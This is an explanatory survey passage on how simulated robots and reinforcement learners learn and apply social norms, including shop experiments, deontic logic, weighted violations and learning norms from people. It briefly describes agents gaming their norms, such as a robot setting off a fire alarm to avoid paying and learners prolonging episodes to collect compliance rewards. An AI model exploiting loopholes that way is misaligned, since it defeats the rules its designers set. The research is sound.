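Abstract policies make it easy to change the goods but not the norms. The norms affect only the rewards during training, so a robot that has learned to pay after picking up the battery will keep doing so in a shop where customers pay first. A designer using a planner could replace the norm and ask for a new plan, but a robot with a learned policy has to train again.

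### Five simulated experiments

Tomic and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop built with a game engine. Robby could step forwards and backwards, turn, pick up an item, pay by wireless transfer and open doors, and each behaviour took one step. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural network's policy in small updates. They ran ten training trials for each learning curve. In the table, "standard" means learning from the full set of inputs.

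| Experiment | Task | Rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shop with 3 items and 3 norms | full adherence only | standard learning succeeded |
| 2 | shop with 13 items and 3 norms | full adherence only | standard learning succeeded in one trial of ten; abstract learning succeeded in almost all |
| 3 | the abstract policy from experiment 2, with a drill as the goods and then in a factory yard | none for direct transfer; full adherence for further training | the policy worked with the drill and in most episodes in the yard |
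| 4 | shop with 13 items and 5 norms | full adherence and bonuses | standard learning improved steadily but not every trial finished; abstract learning did best |
| 5 | a buyer and a seller | full adherence and bonuses | both robots learned near-optimal policies |

The clearest result is from experiment 2. The task, rewards and algorithm were the same in both conditions, so the large difference must come from the inputs and outputs. It is less clear how much the bonuses helped, because experiment 4 had no condition without them. Standard learning did much better in experiment 4 than in experiment 2, even though the task had two more norms, which suggests that the bonuses made a real difference. Restarting the episode worked slightly better than stopping the rewards.

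In experiment 5, a second robot called Kobby acted as the seller. It could move around and accept or decline payments from a nearby robot. Tomic and colleagues added a norm that the seller must receive payment at the place of payment. They also added "equals", the norm about simultaneous payment, so each robot had to learn to wait for the other. Each robot had its own policy and got bonuses for the norms that concerned its role, and both got the reward for full adherence. Neither could earn that reward alone, so both had good reason to cooperate. Kobby had no goods to hand over, and a seller that preferred to keep both the goods and the money would be harder to cooperate with.

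Most of the results are learning curves, which show how much reward the robots collected. We can't tell from them how often a trained Robby still breaks a norm, or which one, and in a real shop that would matter more than its average reward.

### Shopping in a factory yard

The most ambitious claim in the 2019 paper is that a robot can learn norms in one place and apply them in another. When Tomic and colleagues made the drill the goods instead of the battery, Robby found it, picked it up and took it to the register without further training. This is useful, but it follows almost directly from the design, because the policy receives the same kind of signal for both objects and the shop hadn't changed.

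The factory yard was a harder test. A robot called Forky had to find a box on a conveyor belt, lift it and leave it at a container's hatch for disposal. Forky moved at half Robby's speed in a larger space, and the items moved and were sometimes missing. Tomic and colleagues grounded the shop's institution as follows:

| Name in the institution | In the shop | In the factory yard |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Robby | Forky |
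| GetGoods | pick | lift |
| Goods | battery | box |
| Pay | transfer | leave |

(The printed groundings don't list the place of payment, which must be the register in the shop and the hatch in the yard.)

The policy learned in the shop got Forky to the hatch with the box in most episodes. A policy trained from scratch in the yard made no significant progress in 4 million steps. Tomic and colleagues conclude that it is easier to learn in a simple setting and transfer the result to a complicated one that is "normatively-equivalent".

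But nobody buys anything in the yard. Forky puts a box in a container, and no seller receives a payment. People don't accept this as paying, so on Searle's account it can't count as paying. Forky has learned to go to one thing, act on it, carry it to another place and act again. This pattern of movement fits buying a battery and taking out the rubbish equally well. Tomic and colleagues also suggest using the same knowledge to fetch someone a glass of water, with the person in place of the register.

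They could reply that this is what they meant by abstraction. They state that people may use different names for roles and actions in two settings even though the pattern of behaviour is the same. Their model also defines a norm's meaning as a set of trajectories, so two settings with matching trajectories are equivalent by definition. This reply is consistent but makes the claim much weaker. If "pay" can mean dropping a box through a hatch, the experiment shows that skills transfer between tasks with the same structure, which is a good result about learning but is little evidence about social norms.

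Two further experiments could distinguish between the two. The first would train a robot on the same 39 inputs without an institution, using an ordinary reward for carrying an object to a place, and then move it to the yard. If it did as well as Forky, the norms would have contributed nothing to the transfer. The second would keep the social meaning but change the movements, for example by using a vending machine, where a buyer has to pay but there is no register to carry the goods to. A policy that had learned to pay should still work there, but one that had learned to carry things probably wouldn't.

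Learning from scratch in the yard might have worked with bonuses. The comparison used only the sparse reward for full adherence, although experiment 4 showed that bonuses help a great deal in a difficult setting. When Tomic and colleagues trained the transferred policy for another 200,000 steps in the yard, it got no better and its rewards began to fall. This casts some doubt on their proposal that robots could learn norms in simulation and then safely learn the finer details in the real world.

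All five experiments were simulated, with no physical robot. Simulation suits the training, because a learner discovers that it shouldn't leave without paying by doing so, possibly many thousands of times. But the simulated robot picks up a battery in one step that never fails, which leaves out most of what makes the task hard for a real machine. Tomic and colleagues leave real robots to future work, and say that for now a human engineer can decide whether a policy suits a new setting. A conference version, *Learning Normative Behaviors through Abstraction*, followed in August 2020 at ECAI, a European conference on artificial intelligence.

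### Robots that want something else

Despite the paper's title, Robby had nothing to gain by stealing, because all its rewards came from the norms, apart from a small penalty for each step. Real robots usually have a job to do, and the question is whether they would still follow the norms when breaking one would get the job done faster.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One learner received only the reward for its task. The other also received rewards for being predictable, aligning its values with its partner's and taking account of who had the advantage. The second learner did about as well as an agent built on a large language model that used the same principles, and the first did not. This suggests that considerate behaviour doesn't emerge from pursuing the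 task alone. However, these principles are much broader than a norm such as "pay before you leave".

*NormAct* (2026) measures the same gap in planners for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated scene. In tasks where the norm was to return a shared object or wash a used dish, planners that weren't told the norm reached the ordinary goal more than 60% of the time but never complied with the norm. Stating the specific norm raised compliance to 50.0% for shared objects and 42.7% for dishes, and from 0.7% to 71.3% for avoiding private rooms. For waiting in a queue, however, stating the specific norm worked slightly less well than giving a general hint. The results support writing norms down. They also support something like grounding, because general norms often didn't help planners without relevant information about the scene.

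If a robot also has a task reward, the size of the norm rewards matters. A bonus of 0.2 for paying won't stop a robot that gains 5 by skipping the queue. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) avoids this problem because it leaves the reward unchanged and builds obligations into policy improvement, the step in which a learner revises its policy. The learner then pursues its own reward within limits.

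The recent method most similar to the 2019 one is the normative restraining bolt, which punishes a learner when its behaviour matches a formal description of a violation. (Some researchers derive such penalties from defeasible logic.) Someone has to find the right punishments by trial and error, and the robot has to train again whenever a norm changes. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan tackled both problems by treating each norm as a separate objective instead of combining them all into one reward. In 2026, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined restraining bolts with PPO and another deep learning algorithm, because most earlier methods suited only modest numbers of states. Tomic and colleagues had already used PPO in 2019, but for a much simpler purpose, since Robby had no competing goal.

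Research on robot navigation has gone further towards changing how a trained robot behaves around people without retraining it. *RLSLM* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with a rule-based model of how people move around one another. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lets a user choose a trained robot's style, including how closely it passes people, which side it yields to and how much it defers to groups. Schaible, Ji and colleagues demonstrated the differences on real robots, which Tomic and colleagues had not done. But a setting for passing distance is more like Wasik and colleagues' 1.6 metres than a norm about buyers and sellers, and a user would still have to know which setting suits a particular place.

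## Violations, exceptions and conflicts between norms

A trajectory adheres to an institution only if it satisfies every norm, so adding a norm can rule out adherent trajectories but can't make a non-adherent one adherent. This causes problems when a norm has an exception, when two norms conflict, and after somebody has broken a norm.

### A fire alarm during a sale

Suppose Nao has paid and Sally has taken the cash, but the fire alarm goes off before she can hand over the battery, and both leave the building. Nobody has done anything wrong, but if the recorded trajectory ends there, it violates N2 and N4, because Nao hasn't received the battery and Sally hasn't handed it over.

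A designer might add a norm that everyone must leave when the alarm sounds. The evacuation would still break N2 and N4, and staying to finish the sale would now be a breach too. To excuse Sally, the designer has to replace N4 with a weaker norm:

⟦N4′⟧ = ⟦N4⟧ ∪ {(*I*, τ) | ∃*t* ∈ *I* : alarm(τ(*t*)) = ⊤}

A trajectory belongs to this larger set if Sally gives something or the alarm sounds at any point. N1 to N3 need the same change, and the designer has to edit all four norms again for the next exception, such as a power cut that locks the till.

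An exception can also excuse too much. With all four norms changed, Nao can pick up a battery, hear the alarm, leave and never pay. The alarm cancels Nao's duty to pay, and the 2018 formula for "before" holds whenever nobody pays, so this theft adheres to the institution. A better exception would suspend the duties while the alarm sounds and restore them afterwards, but this requires a more complicated formula.

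A robot could even set off the alarm itself to avoid paying. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on robots and programs that learn norms, proposes a preliminary definition of norm avoidance and a partial solution for agents that learn from rewards.

### One agent in two roles

The later version of the 2018 paper allows Roby to be both the buyer and the seller in one sale. This grounding is admissible, since there is one buyer and one seller and Roby can give and take both cash and a battery. But no trajectory adheres. N1 and N4 require Roby to give something. N5 requires whatever the buyer gives to be cash, and N8 requires whatever the seller gives to be the battery, so every time Roby gives something, this must hold:

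usedObject(give, Roby) = cash and usedObject(give, Roby) = battery

The variable has one value at a time, so Roby breaks a norm whether or not it gives something. For the same reason, Roby cannot satisfy both N6 and N7 when it takes something.

In the earlier version, Tomic and colleagues give each agent at most one role, which excludes the unneeded case of an agent buying a battery from itself. This restriction doesn't prevent conflicts between two simultaneous sales. Suppose Sally is selling Nao a battery while she buys a used motor from Tom. Each sale has its own grounding, and Sally has only one role in each. The first grounding requires everything she gives to be a battery, and the second requires everything she gives to be cash, so no trajectory that covers both sales can adhere to both.

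The contradiction arises because the "use" norms apply to everything Sally gives, whoever receives it, not because people's actual norms conflict. If the sales happen one after the other, a designer can split the record between them. If the sales overlap, the norms have to specify the recipient, but a triple has no room for one.

### A customer who comes back to pay

Suppose Nao takes a battery from the counter, leaves without paying, and returns an hour later with the cash. Most people would think better of it than of a robot that never came back. Under the 2018 formulas, the robot that stays away leaves N1, N3 and N4 unmet. The robot that returns breaks N9 because it pays after taking the battery, and it still leaves N4 unmet because Sally never gave it anything. Neither trajectory adheres to the norms, and the model doesn't rank one above the other.

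A designer could try adding a norm that anyone who has taken goods without paying must return and pay. This does not change the set of adherent trajectories. In every trajectory that satisfies N1 and N9, the buyer pays before taking anything, so the new duty never applies.

The gap affects planning and learning as well as checking. Once Nao has the unpaid battery, no later action can make the whole trajectory adherent, so a planner that treats norms as strict constraints returns no plan. Robby, the learner in the previous section, also had no incentive to make amends, because after a breach its training either stopped the partial rewards or restarted the episode.

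### A game inside a school

Norms from different institutions can also apply at the same time. Tomic and colleagues point out that children playing a game in a school must still follow the school's norms, and leave the relation between the two institutions to future work.

When two institutions apply at once, it may be impossible to adhere to both. Suppose the letter game takes place in a school that forbids pupils to talk in the classroom, and the floor with the letters is in the classroom. The runner has to say a word, so no trajectory adheres to both institutions. The teacher who set up the game presumably meant to lift the ban on talking.

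Resolving conflicts between institutions requires ranking individual norms rather than whole institutions. If the game always takes priority over the school, a runner may leave the school grounds to escape the catcher, and if the school always takes priority, nobody can play. People let the game override the school's norm about talking but not its norm about leaving. Pereira's controllers let one institution pause the others, but pausing the school would suspend both norms.

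### Deontic logic and duties that follow a breach

Logicians have studied these problems for decades in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The formula O*p* means "it ought to be the case that *p*", and in the standard version of the logic it is true if *p* holds in every ideal world. According to Tomic and colleagues, deontic logic became the dominant tool for modelling norms in computer science because other methods couldn't describe behaviour that is illegal but possible.

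An adherent trajectory is much like an ideal world, so their model shares some weaknesses of the standard logic. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes one of these, normative explosion, in which a single conflict of duties makes everything obligatory. Similarly, if "obligatory" means "true in every adherent trajectory" and no trajectory is adherent, then everything is trivially obligatory, including that Nao burn down the shop.

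A duty that takes effect when somebody breaks another duty is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, it ought to place an order next. The best-known puzzle about such duties comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) illustrates the duties in it with a manager and her budget:

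- The manager ought to review the budget.
- If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval.
- If she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it.

Now suppose she doesn't review it. Let *r* mean that she reviews the budget and *s* that she submits it. A natural translation into standard deontic logic is O*r*, O(*r* → *s*), ¬*r* → O¬*s*, and ¬*r*. The first two formulas imply O*s* and the last two imply O¬*s*, so she both ought and ought not to submit the budget. Other translations avoid the contradiction, but they make one formula follow from another, even though the English sentences are logically independent.

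*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists many proposed solutions, including carefully distinguishing the times at which duties apply. That works for Nao, because the duty to pay first applies when it takes the battery and the duty to return applies later. It doesn't work when both duties concern a single act, as in another pair from *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, in which one ought not to kill, but someone who does kill ought to do so gently.

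A more general solution is to rank worlds instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. *Dyadic obligations* (2024) describes logics that do this. In such a logic, "if *p*, then *q* is obligatory" is true when *q* holds in the best of the worlds where *p* holds. In the best worlds where Nao buys the battery, it pays first. If it has already taken the battery without paying, the best worlds are those where it comes back and pays. If the fire alarm sounds, the best worlds are those where everyone leaves. The ranking therefore handles both exceptions and breaches, but someone has to supply it.

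### Putting a price on each breach

Norman, Gasparini and Kollingbaum (2018) point out that an agent may break a norm now to avoid a more serious violation later. To make that choice, the agent needs a way to compare violations. Kasenberg and Scheutz provide one by defining a norm as a pair ⟨*w*, φ⟩, where φ is a formula of linear temporal logic and *w* is a positive number representing the norm's importance.

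Their robot works in a Markov decision process whose probabilities it knows. The method has four parts:

1. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the robot's history step by step and tracks whether the history satisfies the formula.
2. At every step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it.
3. If the robot suspends a norm, that norm's automaton skips the step, and the robot incurs a cost of *w*.
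4. A planner looks for the policy that satisfies the norms on the remaining steps at the lowest expected cost.

Let *x*ᵢ(*t*) be 1 if the robot suspends norm *i* at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The total violation cost is then

Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(*t*)

where γ is the discount factor. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, puts it more simply: the cost of breaking one norm is the discounted number of steps that one would have to delete from the history, at a minimum, for the rest to satisfy it.

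Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a two-room home with one person. The robot had up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200), and don't injure people or let them come to harm (40,000). They set γ to 0.99.

| Scenario | Cost of the main options | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
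| The person keeps making messes and the battery runs down | short breaks from cleaning cost less than never cleaning again | cleans for as long as it can, then recharges |
| A puddle would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | waits, and cleans the other room if necessary |
| Broken glass could injure the person, and the robot can't warn them | leave it for one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | vacuums up the glass and damages itself |
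| The same, but the robot can interrupt a phone call to give a warning | warn and never clean up: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | gives the warning and leaves the glass |

The 5,001 in the third scenario is the sum of 1 for the dirty floor and 40,000 × 0.125 for the chance that the person walks in. In the fourth, the person is still on the phone with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The penalty for never cleaning again is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

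The robot's choice depends heavily on the discount factor, as this last figure shows. The total penalty for neglecting a duty of weight 1 can never exceed 100, even if the robot neglects it forever, so the robot will never damage itself just to clean a floor. If γ were 0.995, the penalty would be 200 for leaving the glass and about 4 more for the warning, so the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

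Weights also allow a robot to risk a serious harm to avoid a lesser one, if the serious harm is unlikely enough. With weights of 40,000 for injuring someone and 200 for damaging itself, the robot would accept a 0.4% risk of injuring someone, an expected penalty of 160, to avoid damaging itself. That may be a defensible choice, but few designers would notice it from the weights alone. Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves, so the scenarios mainly show that the planner applies them as intended. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) addresses how an agent could learn the weights by observing behaviour.

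The method could handle the customer who comes back if the designer used the formula "the buyer never has unpaid goods." If its weight is *w*, keeping the battery forever would incur a penalty of 100*w*, while returning it or paying after ten steps would incur about 9.6*w*, so Nao would have a reason to go back soon. The formula "the buyer eventually pays" wouldn't work, because deleting steps from a history without a payment can't produce one with a payment.

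Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the robot has to know the probabilities of what will happen next, which it rarely does in practice, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. With the nine trading norms, the robot would have to consider 2⁹ = 512 combinations of kept and suspended norms for every ordinary action. Kasenberg adds that linear temporal logic has no operators for obligation or permission, so it isn't sufficient for complex reasoning about duties. According to Neufeld and colleagues, a successor from 2020 uses a preference ordering over norms but still needs a model of the environment.

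### Rules that other rules can defeat

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, starts with exceptions to norms. A driver may not proceed at a red light, but may turn right if it is safe. To apply these rules, a program must encode that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the prohibition, and what counts as safe.

Neufeld writes such norms in defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rule. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows. The conclusion of a defeasible rule follows unless there is evidence against it. A defeater proves nothing itself but can block a defeasible rule. The logic also has a superiority relation, which determines which of two conflicting rules wins. The fire alarm then takes two lines:

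- *paid* ⇒ₒ *give*: if the buyer has paid, the seller ought to give the goods.
- *alarm* ⇝ₒ ¬*give*: if the alarm is sounding, she is permitted not to.

The second line is a defeater. While the alarm sounds, a program can't derive that Sally ought to hand over the battery, but the duty returns when the alarm stops. The designer can add this exception without editing the first line, which is impossible in an institution where every norm has to hold. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because adding a rule can remove conclusions.

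To connect the rules to a learner, Neufeld used the normative supervisor, a program that Neufeld and three colleagues had introduced in 2021. In every state, the supervisor combines the norms with the current facts and runs a theorem prover to determine which actions the norms forbid. It originally worked as a filter that removed forbidden actions, or chose a "lesser evil" if every action was forbidden. In the 2022 paper it also gives the learner a penalty *p* < 0 for each forbidden action:

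*R*(*s*, *a*) = *p* if the norms forbid action *a* in state *s*, and 0 otherwise

The learner keeps this penalty separate from its ordinary reward. Neufeld tried two ways of combining them. One adds the two, with a weight on the penalty large enough to put compliance first. The other considers only the most compliant actions and picks whichever earns the most reward. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty, *p*, doesn't affect which policies are most compliant, because changing *p* multiplies every policy's total penalty by the same factor. A tiny penalty is therefore enough, but only because the method already gives compliance priority.

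The tests used the game Pac-Man, in which the player can eat ghosts for extra points after eating a power pellet. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. On a small board with one ghost, Neufeld trained each player for 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000. The two ways of combining the rewards gave identical results.

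| Player | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Filter during play | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties and filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every breach but ruined the player's game, because the player had learned to play without the norms. Neufeld compares this to a driver who discovers that a road is private only on reaching it and has to turn back. With the penalties alone, the player learned to take the norm into account when planning, but still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With both the filter and the penalties, it ate one ghost, by accident.

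Neufeld then added a norm that permits eating blue ghosts. The trained player went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the player with no norms, so the added norm had allowed more behaviour, as a permission should.

A larger maze with two ghosts was harder, and the learner had to estimate the value of its actions from a few features of the board. With the penalties added to its reward, it ate about 0.02 ghosts of each colour per game, compared with more than 0.8 without norms. A version that strictly put compliance first never left its starting position, where it couldn't break any norm. When Neufeld allowed the learner to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, it still avoided both, because its features didn't distinguish their colours. After Neufeld added features that did, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. The learner's features therefore have to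 capture the differences that its norms depend on.

Neufeld also identifies two cases that the penalties handle badly. In the first, one norm overrides another, and the learner gets no penalty. That is right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but less so for an agent whose own actions caused the conflict. The second case is a contrary-to-duty obligation, where an agent ought to do *a* but, if it doesn't, ought to do *b*. The method punishes *b* and another alternative *c* equally, so the agent has no reason to choose *b*.

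This problem should not arise when the customer comes back, because by then the unpaid battery is part of the current state, and an ordinary conditional rule can require Nao to pay for it. The problem remains when both duties concern the same choice, as with killing gently. Neufeld's (2023) dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extends the method with "violation counting", which takes into account how badly an action breaks the norms.

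### Punishing descriptions of violations

The restraining bolts from the previous section again use temporal logic. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, because rewarding compliance would let a learner exploit conditional norms. A buyer who never takes anything satisfies "pay before you take", so a learner could keep collecting rewards just by prolonging the episode.

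An obligation to do α when β holds becomes the violation formula eventually(β ∧ ¬α). An obligation to achieve α before a deadline δ becomes eventually(β ∧ (¬α until δ)). For the unpaid battery, a designer could write:

- eventually(*take* ∧ ¬*paid*): Nao takes something it hasn't paid for.
- eventually(*unpaid* ∧ (¬*pay* until *closing*)): Nao has something unpaid and doesn't pay before closing time.

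A robot is punished once if it comes back and twice if it stays away, so contrary-to-duty obligations can be handled without any special logic. Neufeld and colleagues report case studies covering these obligations, exceptions and deadlines. In the 2025 version, the automaton for each formula also resets after a violation, so a second theft is punished again.

The 2025 version adds priorities. A designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates punishments large enough to enforce the ranking, so the designer doesn't have to guess values such as 200 and 40,000. Neufeld and colleagues also keep a separate estimate of future violations for each norm. They can switch off a learned norm by setting its weight to zero. They prove that if the norms never conflict, an optimal policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm at once. If norms do conflict, the higher-ranked norm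 takes priority, but the ranking doesn't resolve conflicts between equally important norms.

Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, this learner doesn't need to be given the probabilities in its environment. Its 2026 successor uses deep learning to extend the approach to larger settings.

### Adding priorities to an institution

An institution could borrow from either approach. The simplest change would be to give each norm a weight and replace the yes-or-no test with a cost:

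cost(*I*, τ) = Σ *w*(*norm*) · *v*(*norm*, *I*, τ)

Here *v* measures how often or how long the trajectory breaks the norm. A trajectory with a cost of zero is adherent in the old sense, so existing institutions would keep their meaning. Existing solvers for weighted constraints could replace the strict ones that Tomic and colleagues use for verification.

The designer would have to define *v* for every qualifier, because a set of trajectories only shows whether a qualifier is satisfied. The violation sets in the 2019 paper are a start, since they let a program detect when a norm becomes violated. The planner would also need to consider only trajectories that are still physically possible. Otherwise it would choose one in which Nao paid an hour ago, even if Nao is already outside with the unpaid battery.

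Weights don't provide exceptions. The institution would need something like a defeater to express them, and the meaning of a norm would then depend on the other norms. A program could no longer check N4 in isolation, and a person reading N4 would have to look for everything that might override it. This seems worth the trouble for fire alarms, but it makes the institution more complex and harder to inspect.

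A ranking of the trading norms could be a fifth component of the tuple. But neither the game's institution nor the school's refers to the other, so the designer would have to specify a ranking between their norms outside both tuples, for each place, together with the groundings.

Even a clear ranking can fail if other factors change the strength of the norms. Neufeld discusses Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot called Speedy must put obeying orders above protecting itself. Speedy is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its rule of self-protection, and its orders are weak. The two rules balance, and Speedy circles a dangerous selenium deposit until a human puts himself in danger to break the loop. Fixed priorities would have prevented this, although they can leave a robot standing still, as with Pac-Man in the larger maze.

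Priorities also cannot repair a badly written norm. As an earlier section showed, returning a faulty battery for a refund breaks more norms than stealing one. A designer could make the refund count as a less serious violation than the theft by giving the "use" norms very small weights. But those norms also stop Nao from paying with a motor, so doing that would hardly count as a violation either. The designer would do better to write a separate institution for refunds.

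## Where the norms come from

Whoever writes a separate institution for refunds must know how refunds work. Tomic and colleagues could write the nine trading norms themselves because nearly everyone knows how to buy a battery. Fewer roboticists know what nurses expect of each other on a ward. A designer without this knowledge can ask the people concerned, watch them, or consult a model trained on human-made text and images.

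### Asking people

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, set out a method that they developed at Brown University. They define a norm as a tuple:

*N* = ⟨*S*, *C*, *A*, *D*_f, *P*⟩

*S* is a community, *C* a context and *A* an action. *D*_f measures how strongly people in the community demand the action from each other, from −1 for the strictest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strictest prescription. *P* measures how far they comply. A norm needs both demand and compliance. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it from each other, so it is only a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm, because people do it and expect it of others. The trading institution has nothing that corresponds to *S*, *D*_f or *P*.

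Malle and colleagues tried two ways of finding out a community's norms. In the first study, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and had a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there or not allowed to do. The team then listed the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions listed, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. This supports describing each kind of situation separately, as institutions do.

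In the second study, 100 people judged whether actions were prescribed or prohibited in a place. Half of the actions came from that place's list and half from the lists for other places. Over 90% of participants recognised the place's own prescriptions, but about half also accepted prescriptions from the other lists. Some of those may apply in both places. Still, designers who only ask people to confirm norms will probably collect too many, and if they only ask for lists, they will miss norms that nobody thinks to mention.

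The answers give the robot a starting set of norms, which people then correct in a game. For example, a nurse-assistant robot proposes a plan for delivering Ms Jones's medication, and a human teacher comments on it, correcting the robot if it has misjudged the situation, left out a norm or given one the wrong strength. The game takes place in text or virtual reality, so the robot's mistakes do no harm. Malle and colleagues had not run a full test of the method when they published it.

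A robot could also learn norms from what people say in passing. Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), develops the mathematics for learning from sentences such as "you should not eat in the library." One difficulty is that people contradict themselves. Suppose a friend said weeks ago not to help her cook, and now says, "Help me cook these vegetables." Under Olson's rules, the later statement overrides the earlier one where they conflict, so the robot should help with the vegetables.

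Different speakers also contradict each other. In another of Olson's examples, Karli, who has moved to an island, tells a visitor that people there don't have to wear shoes in public, which means that shoes are either optional or prohibited. Then Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put his shoes on. The visitor should presumably trust Karli more, because she was speaking freely.

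Olson represents this with belief functions, which can assign weight to a set of answers without dividing it among them. Suppose the visitor considers Karli's statement 90% reliable and Demarcus's 30%. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such evidence, works as follows:

| | Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Demarcus: no information (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Karli: not obligatory (0.9) | contradiction, 0.27 | not obligatory, 0.63 |
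| Karli: no information (0.1) | obligatory, 0.03 | undecided, 0.07 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which gives about 0.86 for "not obligatory", 0.04 for "obligatory" and 0.10 undecided. Olson modifies this rule and requires, among other things, that considering the same statement twice have no effect. Under the original rule, counting Karli's remark twice would raise its weight from 0.9 to 0.99.

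Olson suggests that listeners estimate how reliable a speaker is by considering how honest they themselves would be in the same position. This is plausible for a person who has worked for a boss, but it's less clear how a robot would make the estimate, since it has no experience of risking a job.

### Watching people

Observation demands less of people's time than surveys, and it can capture norms that they follow without thinking. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, propose a very cautious way to learn from it. Their learner watches agents that it assumes to be following the norms, and applies three rules:

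- If every agent it has seen in a state took the same action, that action is obligatory there.
- If agents took different actions in that state, all of those actions are permitted.
- Any action it has not seen is forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

The learner then learns its task using only obligatory and permitted actions. Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, where the learner had to find the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had inferred an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions it might need to move from. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. It also broke no norms while learning.

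The demonstrations came from another program, which Scheutz and Little had trained with penalties for breaking norms that somebody had already written. Hand-written monitors detected breaches such as shoplifting, blocking the exit and coming too close to another shopper. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can copy compliant behaviour quickly, but it doesn't test whether the learner could discover norms by watching people.

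A second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It compares several shopping trips, finds the locations they share and records which facts changed between them. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These obligations don't depend on exact positions, so they should transfer more easily to another shop.

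*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) presents a system that learns more readable rules. A reinforcement learner works out how to reach its goal, and the system picks a move that the learner favours but no expert has made. A logic program then searches for a general rule that would prohibit the move. The system turns the rule into a penalty for the learner, and the cycle repeats.

In a traffic simulation, the system learned that a car must not leave the road or enter a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added a pothole and examples of experts driving round it. Because breaking a rule only incurs a penalty, the car could learn to leave the road briefly and continue to its goal. Newer rules carry larger penalties. This works for the pothole, but it could also let a recent parking rule outweigh an older one about red lights. Deane and Ray report no scores, so it's hard to tell how reliably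 the system finds the right rules.

The pothole rule printed in the paper also seems to contain a mistake. If it is read the same way as the junction rule, it prohibits every move except driving into the pothole. The error may be only in the printed version, but it shows an advantage of readable rules, which is that a person can find such mistakes without running the car.

### Common behaviour and required behaviour

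The main objection to learning norms from observation is that people do many things that nobody requires of them. If every customer in Sally's shop habitually started with the left-hand aisle, Scheutz and Little's learner would classify turning left as obligatory. A right turn that saved time would also be the kind of move that Symplex is designed to prohibit, because the learner favours it and no expert makes it.

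The supermarket results contain similar errors. The 278 obligations are mostly duties to step in a particular direction, but nobody would blame a shopper for taking a different route. The more general obligations include getting a basket and putting something in it, so a shopper would break a norm by carrying a single carton of milk to the till or by leaving without shopping. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the obligations their learner infers may simply be the best actions.

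More observations help if people behave differently. As soon as one customer turns right, the learner treats both directions as permitted. But by the same rule, it treats payment as optional once one customer leaves without paying. Scheutz and Little avoid this by assuming that everyone the learner watches follows the norms. In a real shop, someone who already knows the norms would have to choose which customers it watches.

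Mistaking habits for duties may not matter much if a robot only has to regulate its own behavior. A robot that treats turning left as a duty will always turn left, which is harmless but sometimes slow. The mistake matters more if the robot also judges people, because it would report an innocent customer for turning right. It also matters when norms conflict, since the robot might refuse to turn right even to get out of someone's way.

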